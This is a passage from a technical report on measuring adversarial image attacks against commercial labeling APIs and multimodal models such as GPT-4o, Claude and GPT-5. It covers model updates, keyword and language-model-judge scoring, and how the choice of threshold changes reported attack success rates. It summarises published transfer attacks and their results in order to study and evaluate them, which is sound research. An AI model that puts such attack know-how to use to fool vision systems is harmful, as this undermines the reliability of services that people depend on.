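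The two papers also measure different things, since Mao and colleagues calculate a matching rate even for untargeted attacks. They classify only CW2 and BLB as targeted algorithms, and these have matching rates of about 4%. The regression implies rates of about 1% on Amazon and less than 1% on Baidu. These rates are close to the 2% that Liu and colleagues found on Clarifai with one surrogate, so the two papers mostly don't contradict each other.

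Some of the matches counted in each matching rate may also have existed before the attack. DeepFool makes very small changes and has the lowest misclassification rate, yet its matching rate is twice that of CW2. DeepFool tends to push an image into a neighboring class, and a service may already return a label for that class before the attack. LLC targets the class to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability, and it has the lowest matching rate, although its changes are larger than DeepFool's.

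Attacks that failed to fool the surrogate could also add false matches, because the "target" is then the correct class. Probably no more than about 4% of the attacks failed this way, because Baidu still recognized about 81% of the altered images and a higher failure rate would have raised its matching rate above 2.9%. All four services received the same images, so these failures can explain at most about 4 of Google's 10 points. Matches that existed before the attack could explain some of the rest, but the paper gives no baseline for the target classes.

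## When the service changes or answers in free text

A vendor can replace the model behind an API without changing the API. The new model may return different labels or score them differently, so an equivalence dictionary and a cut-off that worked for one test may be wrong for the next.

### How much the services change

Cummaudo and colleagues sent the same photographs to Amazon, Google and Microsoft over 11 months, in a 13-week run in 2018 and a 17-week run that ended in March 2019. They resent their two larger sets, of 1,650 and 5,000 images, about every eight days. One service, which they don't identify, changed its top label on 16.2% of the 1,650 images and 5.9% of the 5,000. They describe the top labels as otherwise stable. When the top label stayed the same, its score moved by about 0.00001 at most, a change they attribute to noise.

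Two of the three services also changed the capitalization of their labels during the study. A script that treats "Dog" and "dog" as different labels would count correct responses as errors. Converting all labels to lower case prevents this.

*HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022), a later study over a longer period, found larger changes. It covers over 1.7 million responses collected from commercial APIs between 2020 and 2022, for six tasks including speech recognition and image labeling. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of API and dataset tested.

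For image labeling, they queried Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, Everypixel, in October 2020 and again in February 2022. They measured accuracy as the number of labels that the response and the dataset share, divided by the number that appear in either. On COCO, a set of 123,287 photographs with 80 kinds of object, Everypixel's accuracy fell from 47% to 27%, while Microsoft's rose by about 10 points and Google's by about 1. Whether accuracy rises or falls can also depend on the images, since Google's fell by 1 point on a second dataset and rose by 3.7 on a third.

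Accuracy alone understates how much the responses changed. Everypixel returned the same set of labels for fewer than 30% of the COCO images. This measure is strict because one new label makes the whole set different, but a single label can also determine whether a response matches a class.

The scores for image labels moved less, by under 3 points on average on COCO. Everypixel's scores rose on every dataset while its accuracy fell, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the update removed some correct labels with low scores. To a tester, this would look like a higher cut-off. Scores can move much further in other tasks. The average confidence of Microsoft's speech API on a set of spoken digits rose by 31.7 points in a year, while its accuracy fell slightly. If an image-label API changed that much, a cut-off from the year before would be far too lenient.

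When Chen and colleagues repeated the image-labeling test in August 2022, six months after the second round, little had changed. Together with the earlier study, this suggests that vendors update these models only occasionally. A test lasting a week or two will probably run against one version of the model, but papers published two years apart may well have tested different versions.

Even careful matching by hand can go out of date. Chen and colleagues dropped the class "night" from one dataset because, they write, none of the APIs had that label. Google's documentation shows a street photograph labeled "Night" with a score of 0.804, so either Google added the label later or the researchers missed it.

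### Keeping a test usable after an update

Suppose a tester has 20 photographs from each of ten classes. In every class, the service misclassifies 2 of the unaltered images and 5 of the altered ones. The vendor then renames the only accepted label for one class, as Amazon did when it made "Cell Phone" an alias of "Mobile Phone". If the tester keeps the old dictionary, all 20 images in that class count as misclassified, altered or not.

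| | Unaltered images misclassified | Altered images misclassified | Net rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| After it, old dictionary and old baseline | 10% | 32.5% | 22.5 points |
| After it, old dictionary and new baseline | 19% | 32.5% | 13.5 points |
| After it, new dictionary and new baseline | 10% | 25% | 15 points |

The old baseline makes the attack look 50% stronger than it is. Sending the unaltered images again alongside the altered ones removes most of this overestimate. It also reveals the problem, because the error rate on the unaltered images rises from 10% to 19%.

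The tester can then look at what changed in the responses to the unaltered images. If there are new label names, the dictionary needs another round of matching. If the names are the same but the scores have changed, the tester should choose the cut-off again.

Amazon's DetectLabels makes an update easier to notice because each response includes the version number of the model that produced the labels, in a field called LabelModelVersion. The tester should save this number with every response, along with the date and the request settings. A request can't specify a version, so the tester can find out that the model has changed but can't go back to the old one.

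In 2019, Cummaudo and colleagues recommended that vendors let customers request the model as it was on a given date. Without that option, saved responses are the only evidence of how an old model behaved.

#### Azure's retirement date

Microsoft will retire Azure's Image Analysis API, which includes the tagging service, on September 25, 2028, and calls to it will fail after that. In its migration guide for Azure in China, Microsoft recommends Document Intelligence for reading text in images. For image embeddings it recommends SigLIP, a Google model that measures how well a text fits an image. It names no direct replacement for tagging.

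SigLIP can classify images, but the customer has to supply the possible labels. A tester could give it the test set's own classes, which would remove the class inconsistency problem. The result would apply only to that setup, not to Azure's tags.

AWS's documentation for DetectLabels gave no retirement date as of August 2026.

### What is left of the match rule

Multimodal language models accept an image and answer in sentences. Such a model might describe a picture as "a dog asleep on a couch", with no scores and no list of labels to rank. The table shows how this affects each part of the match rule.

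| Part of the measurement | Image-label API | Free-text answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original class and target class | Needed | Still needed |
| Accepted labels | A finite list for each class | Nobody can list every possible wording |
| Score and cut-off σ | The service supplies the score | No score from the model |
| Rank | Order of the scores | None |
| Misclassification rate and matching rate | Share of altered images | Same definitions |
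| Clean baseline | Needed | Still needed |

The tester can replace the old condition by counting class c as a match for an answer t if J(t, c) > τ. J is the score from some method of comparing the answer with the class, and τ is a threshold the tester chooses.

The threshold τ resembles the old cut-off σ, but it applies to a score from the tester's own measuring tool rather than from the model under attack. A low score under σ suggests that the model has low confidence, whereas a low score under τ may only mean that the tool handled an unusual wording badly.

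Some answers match neither class, such as a refusal or a description of the picture as "blurry" or "abstract". A script would count both as misclassifications, so the tester should report them separately, as with empty responses from a label API. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined failed attacks by three earlier methods on three commercial models and found vague descriptions in 6% to 76% of the responses, depending on the method and the model.

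### Measures for open-ended classification

Researchers who study ordinary accuracy have faced the same scoring problem. Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, asked 13 models "What type of object is in this image?" on ten datasets and scored the answers in four ways:

- Text inclusion is 1 if the class name appears in the answer, and 0 otherwise.
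- Llama inclusion is 1 if a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, judges that the answer fits the class, and 0 otherwise.
- Semantic similarity compares the embedding of the whole answer with the embedding of the class name.
- Concept similarity splits the answer into parts and uses the part most similar to the class name.

Text inclusion is easy to reproduce, but it wrongly rejects "sofa" for the class "couch" and wrongly accepts "trash can" for the class "can". With semantic similarity, extra words such as "a photo of" can lower the score of a correct answer. Concept similarity avoids that problem, but it gives longer answers more chances to match.

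Scores depend heavily on the measure. On two datasets of common objects and places, the model Qwen2VL 7B scored 46.4% by text inclusion and 78.7% by Llama inclusion. On datasets of cars and aircraft, where a class can be a make, model and year, LLaVA-OV 7B scored 0.0% by text inclusion and 76.7% by Llama inclusion. That was the highest Llama inclusion score of the 13 models, yet it had the lowest concept similarity. LLaVA-OV 7B probably gave very general answers, such as "car", which the Llama judge accepted.

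In an attack test, a judge this lenient would hide errors in the same way as a dictionary full of broad labels.

Conti and colleagues combine two of the measures to separate vague answers from wrong ones. They call an answer correct if it passes Llama inclusion and specific if its concept similarity is above 0.6, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. For a Caesar salad, "food" is correct but generic, while "pasta salad" is wrong but specific. A tester could use these groups instead of a strict and a lenient dictionary, accepting only answers that are both correct and specific for the strict rate and all correct answers for the lenient one.

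The problem of multiple returned labels also arises with free-text answers. Conti and colleagues used an image-tagging model to list other things in each picture, and found a close match among those tags for 30% to 60% of the wrong answers they examined. The tags may contain errors, but many of these "wrong" answers probably name something that is in the picture.

The wording of the question also affects how specific the answers are. When the researchers asked "What type of flower is in this image?" instead of asking about an object, and made similar changes for other subjects, an average of 12.5% of generic answers became specific. Testers should therefore use the same question for altered and unaltered images, and publish it.

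### Keyword matching

Recent attacks on multimodal models usually try to make the model describe a chosen target image, so the target is a picture instead of a class. Li, Zhao and colleagues introduced a keyword measure for testing their attack, M-Attack. It works in these steps:

1. A person writes several keywords for the target image, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake".
2. The model under test describes the altered image.
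3. GPT-4o looks for each keyword in the description. If the exact word is missing, it looks for something with a similar meaning, such as "chew" for "bite".
4. The tester calculates the share of keywords found.
5. The attack succeeds if the share reaches a threshold of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

With three keywords, the thresholds require one, two or all three to match. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) uses the same measure for a later attack, under which Claude 3.5's answers matched at least one keyword for 37.0% of images.

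Li, Zhao and colleagues used a second measure, in which a language model rates how similar two captions are. The table gives M-Attack's results on both measures for 100 images.

| Rule for success | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one keyword | 82% | 75% | 31% |
| More than half of the keywords | 54% | 53% | 18% |
| All keywords | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Caption similarity above 0.3 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

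The same attack on GPT-4o succeeds 13% or 95% of the time, depending on the rule for counting success. The "over 90%" in the paper's subtitle comes from the similarity rule.

The one-keyword rule is also easy to pass by accident, because a word such as "eating" fits many pictures. The paper's main results don't include unaltered images, but an older attack, AttackVLM, gives a rough baseline. On GPT-4o, it passed the rule for 8% of images whether the limit on pixel changes was 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. Larger changes should have produced more matches if the alterations were causing them, so most of the 8% is probably coincidence.

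### Language-model judges

The similarity measure, which these papers call GPTScore, needs no keywords:

1. The model under test writes a caption for the altered image and another for the target image.
2. A language model, the judge, receives both captions and rates their similarity from 0 to 1.
3. The attack succeeds if the rating is above the threshold.

Li, Zhao and colleagues give the judge a scoring scale. Captions about the same subject should score at least 0.5, even if they differ in perspective or leave out details. Captions that share a general theme but are not highly similar should score 0.3 to 0.5, and unrelated captions should score 0.0 to 0.2. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same instructions.

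On this scale, an attack can meet a threshold of 0.3 even if the model only names something on the same general theme as the target. A threshold of 0.5 is closer to what most people would mean by describing the target image.

#### How the threshold changes the success rate

Li, Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack and an older attack, AnyAttack, on 1,000 images and scored the results at several thresholds.

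| Threshold | M-Attack, GPT-4o | AnyAttack, GPT-4o | M-Attack, Claude 3.5 | AnyAttack, Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 41.9% | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| 0.4 | 61.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.6 | 39.9% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 23.4% | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o by about 25 percentage points and removes four fifths of AnyAttack's successes. Many of AnyAttack's successes at 0.3 were therefore captions that the judge considered only loosely related to the target.

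The rates at 0.4 and 0.5 are identical, as are those at 0.6 and 0.7. The judge's scores evidently took only a few values, so a small change in the threshold can have no effect or a very large one.

On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack does better at a threshold of 0.3, and M-Attack does better at every higher threshold. The gaps at 0.3 and 0.4 could be due to chance, but a paper that reported only one threshold could still have named either attack as better.

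Researchers haven't settled on a threshold. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) calls 0.5 conventional and also reports results at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, while *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) uses 0.3 by default. A reader who compares the two papers' main results without rescoring them could mistake a difference in thresholds for a difference in attacks.

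Newer models show the same sensitivity. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* reports these success rates for one attack:

| Threshold | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97.0% | 85.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.8 | 28.0% | 29.0% | 7.0% |

GPT-5 looks clearly easier to attack than Gemini at 0.3 and about the same at 0.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the hardest to attack at both.

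Reporting the average similarity alongside the success rate doesn't always show which attack is better, because the two measures can rank attacks differently. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* reports one comparison in which, at a threshold of 0.3, a successor to M-Attack succeeds slightly more often than the paper's own attack (80.5% against 79.7%) but has a lower average similarity (0.426 against 0.456).

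### Difficult answers

Suppose the original class is "couch" and the target class is "dog". The table compares the results of text inclusion on six invented answers with a careful person's reading of them.

| Answer | Contains "couch" | Contains "dog" | Careful reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sofa by a window | No | No | Original |
| A piece of furniture | No | No | Original, but vague |
| A puppy on a blanket | No | No | Target |
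| A couch, but no dog | Yes | Yes | Original |
| A dog asleep on a couch | Yes | Yes | Both |
| A hot dog on a plate | No | Yes | Neither |

Text inclusion counts four of the six answers as misclassified, while the careful reader counts two, or three if "a piece of furniture" is too vague to accept. Text inclusion finds the target in three answers and the reader in two. Their results on the target match only for the dog asleep on a couch.

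Language models should help most with synonyms. The keyword instructions from Li, Zhao and colleagues allow similar meanings, so GPT-4o should accept "puppy" for "dog". The difficulty is deciding how close in meaning two labels must be. Kubany and colleagues list "bicycle" and "bike", "child" and "boy", and "road" and "trail" as pairs that exact matching wrongly treats as different. Only the first pair are synonyms, because a boy is one kind of child and many trails are not roads.

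Whether a broader term (a superclass) counts as a match, such as "animal" for "dog", depends on the judge's instructions. Neither set of instructions from Li, Zhao and colleagues mentions broader terms, so the judge decides. The results for cars and aircraft suggest that a judge can accept them very readily. A tester who wants a strict rate should tell the judge to reject them.

Negation is a particular risk for keyword matching, because the first step is to look for the exact keyword, and "A couch, but no dog" contains "dog". A capable model may reject the match anyway, but the instructions don't require it to. The similarity judge is somewhat less vulnerable, because it is instructed to give high scores only to captions that don't contradict each other. Ordinary captions rarely mention what is absent, so the problem is probably small unless the tester asks a leading question such as "Is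 there a dog?"

The similarity score has a bigger limitation when an answer names both the original and target objects. Suppose the original image shows a couch and the target image shows a dog. "A dog asleep on a couch" should get a high score because the judge's instructions allow extra information, so the attack counts as a success even though the answer still names the couch. Similarity to the target caption therefore corresponds to the matching rate and doesn't measure whether the original object has disappeared from the answer.

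To measure both, the tester can run the judge twice, comparing the altered image's caption first with the target's caption and then with the original's. This gives the same four possible outcomes as a label API. Comparing the original's caption with the target's would provide the missing baseline.

### Agreement with people

Li, Zhao and colleagues checked 20% of the keyword results by hand but don't give an agreement rate. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* compares its judge's success rates at a threshold of 0.3 with those from human evaluation.

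| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, default caption prompt | 93.0% | 81.0% | 64.0% |
| Judge, three other caption prompts | 90.0% to 92.0% | 80.0% to 82.0% | 61.0% to 64.0% |
| People | 92.0% | 79.0% | 62.0% |

The totals are close, and changing the caption prompt moves them by no more than three points. This is good evidence that the judge gives about the right overall rate at 0.3, though it doesn't validate the stricter thresholds.

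Similar totals don't rule out disagreements about individual images. For Claude, the judge counted 64 successes in 100 images and people counted 62, so they could have disagreed on as few as 2 images or as many as 74. The true number is probably near the low end, but an image-by-image comparison would show it exactly. Cohen's kappa would be a suitable summary of the agreement.

Testers should include difficult answers in this check. A random sample of captions may contain hardly any negations or answers that name both objects, so a judge could misjudge all of them and still agree with people 95% of the time. Testers could find this weakness with little effort by writing a few dozen examples of each kind.

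The judge is often a commercial model too, so its vendor can change or withdraw it. The tester should save every caption, the full instructions to the judge and the judge's version, because a test can't be rescored from the similarity scores alone.

### Asking the model to choose from a list

A tester can avoid much of this by giving the model a list of classes and asking it to pick one. The answer is then easy to check, but the difficulty of the task depends on the list. Kisel and colleagues gave models four options and found that accuracy was 10% to 15% lower when the wrong options were classes that a standard image classifier often confuses with the right one than when they were random classes. An attack could therefore look weaker just because the wrong options were easy to rule out.

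They also found that accuracy depends on the number and order of images in a request, so sending one image at a time is safest. Even then, the test measures only how the model chooses from the tester's list. A customer who asks for an open description may get an answer that isn't on the list.
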